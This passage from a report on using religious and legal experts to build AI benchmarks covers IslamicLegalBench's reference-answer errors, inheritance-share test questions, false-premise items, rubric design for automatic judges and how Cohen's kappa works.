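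| *FaithfulBench* | Seven religious traditions and secular philosophy | Five of the six authors, one of whom has four of the eight sets |
| Interfaith Benchmark 1.0 | Islam, Christianity and Judaism | The institute's director and a doctoral student on an internship, as of July 2026 |

The *AI Christian Benchmark* would be more accurately titled "AI Protestant Benchmark", because a single tradition marks the answers. The Gospel Coalition says that a score of 65 or more broadly reflects the Nicene Creed, which Catholics, Orthodox and most Protestants share, while a score of 80 or more reflects the network's own founding documents and historic Protestant creeds. A Catholic answer to "What is the gospel?" that gave the sacraments a role in salvation could therefore lose marks for being Catholic. The organisers are open about the thresholds, but they call the result a "theological reliability"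 score, so a reader who sees only the ranking would not know whose theology it measures.

AllFaith also has no Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist university among its members, despite its name. This matters less than it might, because the rubric gives full marks for any mention of a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader. Wingate and colleagues also surveyed 1,125 Americans about where they would expect religion to come up, so that the standard did not depend on the researchers' own views. The consortium's separate study of advice on conversion, which looked beyond its members' faiths, found that nearly every model was biased against Jehovah's Witnesses, BYU reported.

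The choice of questions depends more on which partners took part. Partner organisations added questions from their own traditions, and those from the Jewish tradition dealt with dress codes at work, choosing a spouse and a death in the family. A Hindu partner might have asked about caste and marriage, or about caring for elderly parents. Wingate and colleagues expect to include more faith communities later. Kalman has a different concern, which is that the project, whose idea came from the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, risks treating religion as a special interest seeking better treatment when religious and secular critics of AI could be working together.

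*FaithfulBench* covers the most traditions but has few reviewers for them. Benjamin Olsen, a Byzantine-rite Catholic who has studied Buddhist and Taoist sources, is responsible for the Buddhist, Taoist, Eastern Christian and secular sets, and had not finished reviewing them when the paper came out in September 2026. Walter Scheirer reviews the Catholic set, which includes questions of canon law. He studies how language models handle Catholic discourse and has co-written a book on Catholic social teaching, but the paper lists no training in canon law for him. Kadous and colleagues describe the reviews as an audit by the team and say that independent outside review is still to come.

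The Sunni set shows why outside review matters. It first appeared in *JaleesBench* (2026), in which Kadous and Olsen promised to have a panel of scholars review the scenarios before making any claim about how models ought to behave. A month later they reused the set in *FaithfulBench*, with Kadous as the only named reviewer. He has studied the Islamic sciences for 15 years under a recognised jurist and can certainly recognise a misquoted hadith, but he is unlikely to notice his own blind spots in scenarios he helped to create.

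None of the four projects is led by Hindus or Buddhists, and none has a set of Hindu scenarios. Hindus have taken part in consultations, including Anthropic's April meeting. The Hindu Temple Society of North America also attended a meeting about AI alongside Sikh, Baha'i and Christian groups, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The organisers want to agree on "norms or principles" for companies to follow, which is very different from writing the questions and marking the answers.

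### Terms of work

Experts who accept an invitation need to know what they are agreeing to. The most detailed evidence on this comes from the Notre Dame study of a chatbot for lecturers, in which Szymanski and colleagues interviewed the teaching consultants who helped build it. The consultants, who worked at the same university as the developers, joined because they were curious, had the time, were paid and, above all, trusted the people asking. One looked forward to recommending a tool whose designers they knew, rather than something from "some company somewhere". Another, who was often the most sceptical person in meetings about AI, was glad that the team had wanted a sceptic.

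The consultants said that they would have been less comfortable giving their expertise to a commercial project. A company that recruits lawyers or muftis starts without that trust, so it has to put in writing the assurances that university colleagues may accept informally. A mufti also risks more than a teaching consultant does, because worshippers may take the mufti's name on a product as a religious endorsement.

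Experts' hours matter as well as their pay. The team recruited 18 experts to chat with a program that simulated a lecturer in need of advice. The experts were paid by the hour, typed their replies whenever it suited them, and produced more than 130 conversations. One expert could manage only two or three conversations at a sitting, or 15 to 20 minutes, because the problems were so similar. They picked out the more unusual ones to stay interested and thought speaking would be less tiring than typing. When the developers later asked experts to score the chatbot's answers, this was so tedious that the developers took over the scoring.

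A plan that needs three hours of continuous marking will probably fail, or produce careless marks in the third hour. Kadous and colleagues kept the load small by asking each reviewer for 42 checks, two on background documents and four on each of ten sample scenarios. This reduced coverage, and the Sunni reviewer was asked to check only 7 per cent of that set's 140 scenarios.

Paying experts by the hour rather than by the answer gives them no reason to rush. It may also suit religious law better. The Mishnah, the earliest code of rabbinic law, voids the judgments of a judge who takes a fee for judging, although the Talmud lets a judge accept compensation for lost working time. The fee should also cover training. Several consultants struggled to remember whether they were judging the chatbot or the criteria for judging it, and one wanted to see the criteria beforehand to connect them with their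 own work. An hour of paid preparation would have cost the team little.

Consent was harder. "I'm giving it all my tips and tricks," said one consultant, who also suspected the program was meant to take their job. The developers used those tips to help train the chatbot as well as test it. The 130 conversations were too few for training, so they generated 1,000 artificial ones in the same style and did not check them directly before using them. Szymanski and colleagues found that this was within the approved uses of the data but increasingly separated the experts' contributions from the experts themselves. The researchers recommend that consent forms state whether the material is for training, evaluation or deployment. They also suggest licences that limit its use, for example to one organisation, and rewards beyond the hourly fee, such as authorship or a share of the rights.

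Artificial data also makes it harder for experts to withdraw. On average, each expert contributed about seven conversations, and the team made nearly eight imitations of each one. If an expert pulled out, deleting their seven or so conversations would leave about 55 imitations behind, along with a model that had already learned from them. A right to withdraw has little effect unless the developers record which expert each imitation came from and let experts withdraw everything up to a set date before training.

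Some material should never reach the developers. The Notre Dame team first wanted to record real consultations, but gave up because lecturers might have been less open and the teaching centre would have had to change how it worked. Lawyers owe their clients confidentiality, and a Catholic priest may never reveal anything heard in confession. Experts can invent cases based on long experience, like the lawyers' fact patterns in the study of medical AI, but they shouldn't paste in a client's email.

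Credit can help or harm an expert. Kadous and colleagues name their reviewers and record who made each correction. They credit Daniel Slate, who reviewed the Jewish scenarios, with changes to the guide and to the scoring guidance for four of those scenarios. This rewards careful work and tells readers whom to ask about it. But a scholar in Indonesia, where Nahdlatul Ulama bars Muslims from adopting AI's answers as a guide to practice, might prefer to help anonymously. Experts should be able to choose whether they are named, and to approve any sentence that describes their work.

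The Notre Dame findings come from one team at one university, and the study ended before the chatbot went into use. The consultants might have felt differently about their fee if the university had later sold the tool.

### Participation without power

Even well-paid experts may lend a project their reputation without changing anything. Mona Sloane and co-authors criticised the whole field for this in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), calling it "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. A great deal of machine learning already depends on work that its developers barely acknowledge, such as labelling images. Consultation gathers opinions, usually for a short time, but doesn't change who makes the decisions. Participation as justice requires lasting relationships in which the people affected share power. Presenting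 work or consultation as justice makes a company look accountable when it isn't.

Anthropic's dialogues were consultation, and critics could call them "ethics washing", the use of religion's moral seriousness to improve a company's image. Green rejects the charge. He told Scientific American that the company seemed sincere, and that religious thinkers would quickly spot a fake and a backlash would follow. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at the University of Oxford, doubts it is worth trying to work out whether executives are sincere. She would look at their actions and business incentives.

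Véliz has the better argument. Green is probably right that the staff were sincere, but sincere people can listen carefully and then do nothing. Because outsiders can't inspect anyone's motives, they have to judge the company by its decisions, which they can do only if it publishes them. If a panel made 20 recommendations, and the company accepted five and published its reasons for rejecting the other 15, that would answer the critics better than warm accounts of the meetings.

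The stronger remedy is to give experts the power to make some decisions, limited to their own field. Hanafi muftis, for example, could have the final say on what the system presents as Hanafi law, and the power to switch those answers off, without any say over how it explains mortgages. Developers can fairly object to a wider veto, since they are legally responsible for the product and no single faith includes most of its users. A panel of Catholic bishops with a veto over a general chatbot would be imposing its judgment on everybody else.

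Experts who write faith-led benchmarks control the questions and can publish embarrassing results without a company's permission, but they can't change the model. David Wingate, who leads the research on AllFaith, told Sinai and Synapses that he hopes to take the findings to the companies, which would decide whether to act on them.

### A model agreement

A short agreement between a developer and an expert could cover the points below. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

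1. The expert advises on a named field, such as Hanafi rulings on worship or tenancy law in Scotland. Neither side will describe the expert as speaking for a whole religion or legal system.
2. The expert has the final say on specified matters, such as whether the system may present an answer as the Hanafi position. The developer decides the rest, and replies to each recommendation in writing within 30 days, with reasons.
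3. The expert works up to ten hours a month, in sessions of no more than an hour.
4. The developer pays an agreed hourly rate, including for training and meetings. Payment never depends on what the expert concludes.
5. Before any scoring begins, the developer explains how the scores will affect the system and sends the rubric a week ahead.
6. The expert consents separately to the use of their material for testing, training, generating artificial examples and publication. Any new use, or any transfer to another organisation, needs fresh consent.
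7. The expert supplies no confidential material from clients, worshippers or students.
8. The expert chooses between named credit and anonymity, and approves any public description of their role.
9. The expert may publish objections, and the developer will link to them wherever it mentions the expert's involvement.
10. The expert may leave at any time and keeps all pay earned. Until an agreed date before training, the developer will delete the expert's material and anything generated from it on request. After that date, it will leave the material out of future versions and tell the expert what it cannot remove.

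## Writing test questions and reference answers

Once experts have agreed terms, their first big job is usually to write the test. Each question needs a reference answer, and a faulty one can do more damage than a bad chatbot reply, because every system that answers the question correctly loses marks.

### From 60 books to 718 questions

*IslamicLegalBench*, the test that led Ansari's developers to change models, draws on 38 works of Islamic law, selected by Elmahjub and colleagues from the 60 they surveyed. They wanted books that carry authority within their school and together cover contracts, family, property, torts, crime and finance. The selection also had to span about 1,200 years and several genres, from short manuals to collections of fatwas. The team dropped works that dealt only with ritual, largely repeated another book, or were so common online that models had probably memorised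 them.

An associate professor of law then read all 38 books and wrote 271 questions with answers. Under the professor's supervision, the team turned these into 749 items, set aside 31 as worked examples for prompts, and kept the other 718 as the test. The books come from seven schools: the four main Sunni schools, the Twelvers, the Zaydis (a Shi'i school found mainly in Yemen), and the Zahiris (a literalist school with few followers today).

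The team could write many questions from one book. They used the manual of al-Quduri, an eleventh-century Hanafi jurist, to ask which school the book belongs to, who wrote it, whether it covers a buyer's rights over defective goods, and what conditions it sets for a forward sale. The table shows six of the 13 task types and the share of questions in each that GPT-5, the best of the nine models, got right.

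| Task | Questions | GPT-5 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a named book covers a topic | 267 | 94% |
| Say whether an author cites another jurist, and whom | 83 | 47% |
| List the conditions for a valid contract | 34 | 47% |
| Explain the reason behind a rule | 63 | 78% |
| Apply a rule to new facts | 12 | 50% |
| Compare schools | 5 | 60% |

GPT-5 scored 67.65 per cent overall, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 65.63. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 31. Elmahjub and colleagues ran these tests in the second half of 2025, and the leading companies have since replaced their models.

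The closest thing to a later result comes from a different test, *IslamicTurathBench* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026), which put 3,465 Arabic questions from seven fields of Islamic studies to ten systems between December 2025 and March 2026. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.89 out of 1 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.83. On open questions with no text to consult, they scored 0.80 and 0.68. The models had probably improved, but the two tests are too different to show by how much.

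### What the headline score measures

*IslamicLegalBench* classes about 71 per cent of its items as low complexity, mostly simple recall. These items have less influence on the overall score than their number suggests, because that score is a plain average of the 13 task scores. The five questions comparing schools therefore count as much as the 267 about what a book covers. Each question comparing schools is worth 1.5 points of the total, 53 times as much as one of the 267. If every question counted equally, GPT-5 would score about 77 per cent.

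This makes the ranking fragile. Without worked examples, the four commercial models scored within 1.2 points of one another, so one more correct answer about the schools could have moved the last-place model to first.

The 267 questions seem to come straight from the 271 original pairs. If so, the book always covers the topic and the right answer is always yes. Llama 3.1 8B, which failed most of the test, got 98 per cent of these questions right when it had examples to follow. An author can easily fix this problem by including questions about topics that the book leaves out.

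### What a second author would have caught

Elmahjub and colleagues held that they didn't need to measure agreement between experts on the 271 pairs, because the professor had taken the answers directly from authoritative books. But the professor still had to decide which sentences answer a question and where the answer stops, and another jurist might decide differently. The paper mentions that experts validated the reference answers but gives no figures for how often they objected.

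A forward sale, or salam, is a contract in which the buyer pays now for goods that arrive later. One question asks for the conditions that Abu Hanifa, after whom the Hanafi school is named, set for this contract according to al-Quduri's manual. The reference answer lists six: the contract must state the kind, variety, quality and quantity of the goods, the delivery date, and the amount of the price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 added that the goods must be available and that the parties must name the place of delivery. The paper presents both additions as hallucinations in its main example of models inventing rules.

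Neither requirement looks invented. The *Hidaya*, a twelfth-century Hanafi manual that builds on al-Quduri's, attributes seven conditions to Abu Hanifa, and the seventh is to name the place of delivery if the goods are costly to carry. It also requires that the goods be available from the contract until delivery. Claude's list did omit stating the amount of the price, but a second Hanafi jurist would very probably have questioned the reference answer. The team based another item on that answer. It asks for Abu Hanifa's "exactly 8 conditions" and expects the model to reply that there are exactly six, so a model that correctly said seven might lose marks.

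This weakens one of the paper's main findings. Models did worse at listing conditions than at explaining the reasons for rules, and Elmahjub and colleagues conclude that models lack exact knowledge of the texts and invent plausible details to fill the gap. They are probably partly right, but an incomplete reference answer distorts grading most on list questions, because when a model gives a correct item that the reference omits, the item looks made up.

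A second author would have caught smaller slips too:

- The paper counts its seven schools as four Sunni and three Shi'i, which places the Zahiris among the Shi'a. They are usually counted as Sunni.
- The text promises 38 books, including ten Hanafi works, but the full list has 37, including nine.
- One Zaydi title appears twice, under two authors. The list says that one of them, al-Haruni, died in 1645, but he died in about 1020. The test includes questions on who wrote a book and in which century.
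- A sample question for comparing schools contrasts Abu Hanifa with Abu Yusuf, who was his pupil and also a Hanafi.
- Some questions refer to a page number, which is of little use to anyone with another edition.

A second jurist could have answered all 271 questions from the books, without seeing the first set of answers, in about 68 hours at 15 minutes each. The two could then have discussed only the questions on which they differed. Two other experts later marked a sample of the models' answers, but they did so against the professor's references, so their agreement is weak evidence that those references were correct.

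Gaben and colleagues found a way to check questions that takes less of the experts' time. A researcher with a master's degree in Islamic studies chose passages from 35 books, had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft questions on them, and discarded or edited the drafts. Three professors then reviewed the remaining questions. Next, the team ran several models on the test and looked for signs of a faulty question, such as the strongest models doing badly on it or two automatic judges giving very different marks. The team picked out 462 questions this way for the experts to review again.

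The experts left 350 of the suspect questions unchanged and corrected the other 112, about a quarter, even though professors had already reviewed them. They revised 78 reference answers and changed which option was marked correct on 12 multiple-choice questions. The experts did not recheck the remaining 3,003 questions, so the true number of faults is probably higher. The method would very likely have flagged the forward-sale question. It can't find an error that the reference answer and the models share, which is a reason to also have a second jurist check a random sample.

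### One estate with two right answers

Some faults are in the question itself. Suppose a man dies and leaves a wife, two daughters, a father and a mother. The Qur'an gives the wife an eighth of the estate, the daughters two-thirds together, and each parent a sixth. These shares add up to 3/24 + 16/24 + 4/24 + 4/24 = 27/24, which is more than the whole estate.

Sunni jurists reduce every share in proportion, which is called 'awl. They keep the top numbers and divide by 27 instead of 24, so the wife receives 3/27, or a ninth. Twelver jurists reject this and take the whole shortfall from the daughters' share. They reason that a wife's share can't fall below the lower of the two shares the Qur'an names for her, and that daughters must bear a loss because they can gain from a surplus. The wife and parents therefore keep their 3/24, 4/24 and 4/24, which leaves 13/24 for the daughters.

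With an estate of £216,000, the results are:

| Heir | Fixed share | Sunni schools | Twelver school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wife | 3/24 | 3/27 (£24,000) | 3/24 (£27,000) |
| Two daughters together | 16/24 | 16/27 (£128,000) | 13/24 (£117,000) |
| Father | 4/24 | 4/27 (£32,000) | 4/24 (£36,000) |
| Mother | 4/24 | 4/27 (£32,000) | 4/24 (£36,000) |

Both rules appear in modern statutes. Article 15 of Egypt's 1943 inheritance law divides such an estate in proportion to the shares, while Article 914 of Iran's Civil Code deducts the shortfall from the daughters' shares. Sunni tradition credits the proportional answer to Ali, the first imam of the Shi'a, who supposedly worked it out on the spot in the pulpit, but Twelver jurists don't accept that he taught it.

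A test question that asks only what the wife receives has two right answers, so it must name the school of law. It should also say that the debts and bequests have been paid and that the estate is in money, because many Twelver jurists don't let a widow inherit land. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025) uses almost the same family, with four daughters, to explain proportional reduction, and gives the wife 3/27 without naming a school.

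An author can see that something is odd when the shares total 27/24, but other cases have no such sign. If a woman leaves a husband and both parents, the husband gets half under either system. The Sunni schools then give the mother a sixth and the father a third, and Twelver law does the reverse. Both sets add up to one, so a program that checks the arithmetic would accept either.

Authors who want to cover several schools can write a separate reference answer for each, as Atif and colleagues did for FiqhQA. Gaben and colleagues name the school, author or book in the question where they think it necessary, and for 32 open questions they accept any answer from a fixed list. All six books they used for their questions on Islamic jurisprudence are by Shafi'i jurists or set out Shafi'i law, so a high score in that field is little evidence of how well a model knows Hanafi rulings.

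### Multiple choice or a full answer

Inheritance is a good subject for comparing formats because the final shares can be calculated. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* tested seven models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each with six options. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the questions from fatwas on the website IslamWeb. Four experts in Islamic studies then checked the law and the wording, rewrote ambiguous questions, and removed options equal in value, such as 1/2 and 2/4.

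OpenAI's o3 got 93.4 per cent right and Gemini 2.5 got 90.6, though Gemini may have had an advantage because a related model had written the questions. GPT-4.5 got 74 per cent, and the other four scored below 50. ALLaM, an Arabic model, got 58 per cent on the easier half and 28 on the harder half. *Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases* (AlDahoul, 2025) had three models vote on each answer in a competition that used the same collection of questions. This method got 92.7 per cent and came third.

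Experts also read the models' explanations for 142 questions that all the weak models had got wrong. The explanations showed what kinds of error the models had made, which the chosen options alone could not. Around half of the errors by ALLaM, Fanar and LLaMA 3 were basic, such as misidentifying the heirs or applying the wrong rule about which heirs exclude others. The rest involved adjustments like proportional reduction.

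A correct choice can also hide bad reasoning. One question was about how many shares each daughter receives when a woman dies, leaving a husband, two sons and two daughters. LLaMA's explanation gave each daughter one share, which is correct under the usual division into eight. But it gave the husband half of the estate instead of a quarter, and the daughters together half of the remainder instead of a third, so the two mistakes cancelled out. It also cited a verse that isn't in the Qur'an.

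QIAS 2026, the competition's second edition, therefore dropped multiple choice and required models to identify the heirs, apply the rules and calculate the shares. *MAWARITH* (Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues, 2026) provides 12,500 Arabic cases with full solutions for this kind of test, 500 for testing and the rest for training. An online inheritance calculator produced the shares, two experts added the reasoning and the legal grounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro edited the prose. An expert then reviewed each of the more complicated cases to check that the editing hadn't changed the legal content. A commercial model scored about 90 per cent, and every open-source model scored below 50.

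Bouchekif and colleagues say that their answers follow "the majority opinion". This is more useful than giving no basis, but the user must still work out whose majority they mean. Their test also contains few hard cases. Only 39 of the 500 need proportional reduction, and five need the opposite adjustment, in which heirs share a surplus. A model that could make neither adjustment might still get the final shares right in 91 per cent of cases. Hard cases may well be just as rare in real families, but a test should contain enough of them to show whether the system can handle them.

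The gap between formats is also wide outside inheritance. In *IslamicTurathBench*, the ten systems averaged 0.81 on multiple choice and 0.57 on open questions with no text to consult. Guessing explains some of this gap, because a model that guesses among four options scores 0.25 on average. The two formats also used different questions, so some of the gap may come from subject matter.

Open questions are harder to write well. Three professors of Islamic studies answered a sample of 148 questions from the same test without looking anything up. They scored 0.88 on multiple choice, 0.75 on open questions from memory, and 0.63 on questions about a passage they were given. Reading the passage is unlikely to have made their answers worse. They may have answered briefly, as experts often do, and lost marks for omitting details in the reference answers. If a question requires three reasons, the writer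 should state that in the question.

Multiple-choice questions work well for narrow facts, such as which school a book belongs to, and a program can mark them at almost no cost. But users don't give a chatbot four options, so any test of whether a system is safe to release should consist mainly of open questions.

### Tests written by lawyers

Tests on secular law have relied less on single authors. LegalBench, which Guha, Nyarko, Ho and colleagues released in 2023, had 162 tasks from 40 contributors, including lawyers and law professors who proposed problems they thought worth testing. One task is to decide whether a piece of evidence counts as hearsay. The team sorted the tasks into six kinds of legal reasoning, such as spotting an issue, recalling a rule and applying it. Models' results varied widely from task to task, and Elmahjub and colleagues took this as a reason to use 13 task types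 of their own.

Many of LegalBench's tasks have short answers, often just yes or no, which are very different from what lawyers write for clients. Later tests are closer to legal practice. In November 2025, Scale AI released PRBench, for which 182 legal and financial professionals wrote 1,100 open-ended tasks based on their own work. On the harder legal tasks, the best model at the time scored only 37 per cent.

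When 182 people write a test, a mistake usually affects one task rather than the whole test, but the writers may disagree about how much detail a good answer needs. A team with a small budget could have two or three jurists write the questions and check each other's work.

### Questions with a mistake in them

Users often ask questions that contain a mistaken assumption. A tenant in Glasgow who moved in five years ago might ask how much notice the landlord must give to end the tenancy without a reason. A good answer begins by saying that the landlord needs a reason. Test writers include such mistakes deliberately in false-premise questions to see whether the system points them out.

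Elmahjub and colleagues took the idea of asking questions with a false premise from research on American legal tools. A well-known example is the question of why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 case on same-sex marriage, when she joined the majority. Researchers at Stanford and Yale used such questions, along with ordinary ones, to test products that search legal databases before answering. Lexis+ AI answered 65 per cent of all the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17 per cent. Westlaw's tool answered 42 per cent accurately and hallucinated on 33 per cent.

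*IslamicLegalBench* has 51 false-premise questions. With worked examples in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted the false premise in four of them. GPT-5, which had the best overall score, accepted nine, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from the same company, accepted 44. The difference between four and nine is too small to mean much, unlike the difference between four and 44. Models that did badly on the whole test generally accepted more false premises.

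Most of these questions are unlike anything a worshipper would ask. In 45 of the 51, the mistake concerns a book's school, author or date. One of them contains two errors, that al-Kasani wrote *al-Mabsut* and that he wrote it in the twentieth century, so it is unclear what mark a model should get for catching only one.

The other six are more useful because they misstate a legal rule. One says that a marriage needs four male witnesses and asks what happens if only three attend. According to the reference answer, the marriage needs two men, or one man and two women. That is the Hanafi rule, but Shafi'i jurists require two men, so even when correcting a false rule, the writer has to name the school that the answer follows.

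Experts can write better false-premise questions by drawing on the mistakes they hear at work. A mufti will know which wrong beliefs about fasting come up every Ramadan, and a housing adviser will know what tenants get wrong about deposits. Each false-premise question should also be paired with a similar question whose premise is true. Otherwise, a system that objects to every premise would get full marks.

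### Keeping questions secret

A published test may end up in the next model's training data, and a high score could then mean only that the model has seen the answers. Elmahjub and colleagues released 20 per cent of their questions, roughly 140, and held back the rest. They also preferred books that are rare online, which also reduces this risk.

Outside scholars can't correct reference answers that are kept secret. The published examples have faults, so the 570 or so hidden questions probably do too. Gaben and colleagues instead published everything, including the answers. They warn that models released since then may have been trained on the test, but any scholar who doubts an answer can look it up and object.

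Holding questions back doesn't keep them completely secret either. To test a commercial model, a team normally has to send its questions to the company that runs it. The company doesn't get the reference answers, but it could write its own. Gaben and colleagues had to rely on the operators of one Arabic model to run the test, and withheld the answers from them.

A team can get most of the benefits of both approaches by publishing a fifth of the questions and showing the rest to two outside jurists who agree to keep them confidential. It should then publish how many answers the jurists corrected and the kinds of mistakes they found. Each year it can release the oldest hidden questions and write new ones. Legal questions must be replaced regularly anyway because laws change. For example, the reference answer to a 2024 question about evicting tenants in England may now be out of date, so a system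 that states the current law correctly would be marked wrong.

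## Writing scoring rules and checking an automatic judge

Experts can seldom mark every answer. Elmahjub and colleagues put 718 questions to nine models in two prompt styles, which produced 12,924 answers. If each answer took five minutes to mark, one expert would need 1,077 hours, which is about 27 weeks of full-time work or nine years at ten hours a month. The team therefore had OpenAI's model o3 do the marking and asked two experts to mark a sample of 140 answers, which would take each about 12 hours.

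This arrangement only works if the rubric captures what experts care about and the automatic judge applies it as they would. Both need testing.

### Three workshops at Notre Dame

The fullest account of experts writing rules for an automatic judge comes from education. In the summer of 2025, Szymanski joined the Notre Dame team behind the chatbot for lecturers and followed its meetings and message channels. None of the team's three developers (a project manager, a technical lead and a software engineer) was an expert on teaching.

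To get examples of good advice, the developers first staged and recorded a few consultations, but the transcripts were full of filler and took too long to clean up, as Szymanski and colleagues describe. They then built the simulated lecturer. An automatic judge, using criteria that a team member had written, rated the lecturer's side of its dialogues with experts as good to excellent. The team never directly checked the synthetic dialogues it used for training, only what the chatbot wrote afterwards, so the rubric was its main chance of catching any bad habits the chatbot had learned from those dialogues.

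The developers drafted a rubric from online guides to good practice and found it too generic. The project manager guessed that it would get them to six out of ten and that experts could raise this to nine. The team then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts, for nine hours of expert time. The developers explained the project and the automatic judge, and the experts edited the draft rubric in a shared document. The experts then compared some of the chatbot's answers with the judge's marks, and finally tried the chatbot themselves.

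The comparison was the most useful part. Experts began to understand what the automatic judge did only when they saw its marks and explanations. When they disagreed with a mark, they tried to clarify the wording or the scale. But they couldn't rerun the judge during the workshop to see whether the new wording changed the mark, so they made only minor edits. They also repeatedly judged the chatbot when they were meant to be judging the criteria.

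When the developers took over the tedious marking from the experts, they were confident that the workshops had taught them how an expert would mark. They could have easily checked this by having an expert mark 30 of the same answers and comparing the results.

Two of their later decisions would be risky in law or religion. They reworded the judge's prompt until its marks came closer to those of the experts and developers. That is sensible, but a team that then measures agreement on the same answers will overestimate it. They also doubted the value of any criterion on which nearly every answer scored perfectly, because it didn't help them distinguish their chatbot from a standard GPT model. That is the wrong test for deciding whether a system is safe. Even if neither chatbot has invented a hadith so far, the criterion against inventing them should stay, because the next version might invent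 one.

### A better workshop

A team could avoid most of these problems by separating the tasks that the Notre Dame experts confused:

1. Before meeting, each expert marks ten real answers as pass or fail, without a rubric, and writes a sentence explaining each mark.
2. In a one-hour session, the experts compare their reasons and turn them into criteria. The developers don't mention the automatic judge yet.
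3. In a second hour, the developers run the judge on the same ten answers. The experts discuss only those where its mark differs from theirs.
4. They reword one criterion at a time and rerun the judge at once, keeping a change only if it fixes one mark without spoiling others.
5. A week later, the experts mark 20 new answers that nobody has used to adjust the rubric, and the developers compare these marks with the judge's.

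At five minutes per answer, this takes each expert four and a half hours, three times as long as a Notre Dame workshop. Twenty answers are enough to reveal a badly flawed rubric but too few to measure agreement precisely.

### Building a rubric from a field's own concepts

Developers tend to start with general qualities such as accuracy and clarity, but jurists already have more precise terms for what can go wrong. *Failure Modes for Large Language Models in Islamic Legal Reasoning*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, sorts errors into six categories. Each category pairs a concept from classical jurisprudence with a known type of machine-learning failure and has its own evaluation criteria. The paper draws on chains of transmission, schools of law, grades of certainty (*qat'* for definitive evidence, *zann* for presumptive) and the institutions that give scholars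 their authority. A team could turn these four ideas into marking rules such as the following.

| Concept | An answer fails if it... | A similar failure in secular law |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of transmission | presents a weak hadith as sound | relies on a judgment that a higher court has overturned |
| School of law | gives a Shafi'i ruling to someone who asked about Hanafi law | applies English tenancy law to a flat in Glasgow |
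| Grade of certainty | presents a presumptive ruling as beyond dispute | presents a contested reading of an Act as settled |
| Scholarly authority | declares a couple divorced | tells a tenant that the court will certainly find for them |

Confusion between schools deserves its own line in the rubric. *IslamicMMLU* (2026), a test of Islamic knowledge, found that models gave the wrong school's ruling even when the question named the right one. The best score on questions comparing schools was 76.7 per cent, while the leading model got 89.1 per cent on fiqh as a whole. A reviewer marking only for accuracy could easily miss this error, because the ruling is genuine and may be correctly sourced.

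A good criterion describes something a reviewer can find in the answer. Reviewers will argue less over whether an answer names a school that disagrees than over whether it "respects scholarly disagreement".

Some errors, such as inventing a source, should also fail the whole answer, regardless of its other scores. If a rubric averages five criteria, each worth five points, an answer that gets zero for inventing a hadith and full marks on everything else would still average four out of five, which looks like a good mark.

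The rubric for *IslamicLegalBench* shows how easily scoring rules can go wrong. Reviewers give 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a partly correct one, 0 for an incorrect one and −1 for a refusal. An answer counts as incorrect if it contains "any factually inaccurate information", and as partly correct if it contains some correct information but misses key elements. A list with five right conditions and one wrong one fits both descriptions. Elmahjub and colleagues regard refusing as fairly responsible behaviour, yet they gave it the lowest score, so averaging the scores penalises "I don't know" more than a wrong ruling. It would be safer to record refusals with a label such as "declined" than with a number.

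The rubric also counts every incorrect answer as a hallucination, so it treats misreading a real rule the same as making one up. The published results don't follow this definition consistently, which a few lines of code could have caught. On the 17 questions about legal maxims, with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 is reported to have four wrong answers but only one hallucination, when the team's definition requires at least four.

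### Marking the forward-sale question

The false-premise question about Abu Hanifa's conditions for a forward sale (salam) asks the model to list eight. The reference answer gives six, all of them terms the contract must state.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick listed eight. The first five matched the reference, and the other three were immediate payment, the presence of the price and the ability to deliver the goods. The answer included a caveat that the exact list would need checking against Hanafi sources. The automatic judge gave the answer 0 and flagged a hallucination.

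The score of 0 is defensible because the model accepted a false number. The hallucination flag is harder to defend. The reference answer also says that the seller must receive the price before the parties separate, and that neither price nor goods may be disposed of before possession. Adding those two rules to the six conditions gives eight. The rules govern what the parties do, while the question asks only about terms the contract must mention, but that fine distinction is a weak basis for saying the model invented something. The reference also omits the *Hidaya*'s seventh condition, the place of delivery.

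A jurist could split the mark into separate decisions.

| What the reviewer decides | Marking rule | Llama's result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer reject the number eight? | It must say so; accept six, or seven with the place of delivery | Fail |
| Which of the six terms does it list? | One mark each | 5 out of 6 |
| Does it add rules about conduct, such as prompt payment? | No penalty if Hanafi law contains them | No penalty |
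| Does it add anything else? | Send the addition to an expert | Ability to deliver goes to an expert |

These results are more useful to developers than a single score of 0. The model gets most of the contract's terms right but too readily accepts a user's mistake, and training it on more Hanafi law may not fix that.

*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, lets its automatic judges credit departures from the model solution if they are legally sound. This depends on the judge knowing the law. If a departure concerns a rule in an old Hanafi manual, sending it to an expert is safer.

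### What Cohen's kappa measures

To check a rubric or a judge, a team has two reviewers mark the same answers and measures how often they agree. The simple percentage can mislead, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads carefully. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

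A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two muftis, A and B, mark two sets of 100 answers.

| | Mixed set | Mostly good set |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 50 | 78 |
| Both fail | 30 | 2 |
| Only A passes | 10 | 10 |
| Only B passes | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 52% | 79% |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.05 |

In the mixed set, each mufti passes 60 answers. By chance, both would pass 36 per cent of the answers (0.6 × 0.6) and both would fail 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4), so they would agree on 52 per cent. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58. In the mostly good set, each mufti passes 88, so chance agreement rises to 79 per cent and kappa falls almost to zero, although they disagree on as many answers as before.

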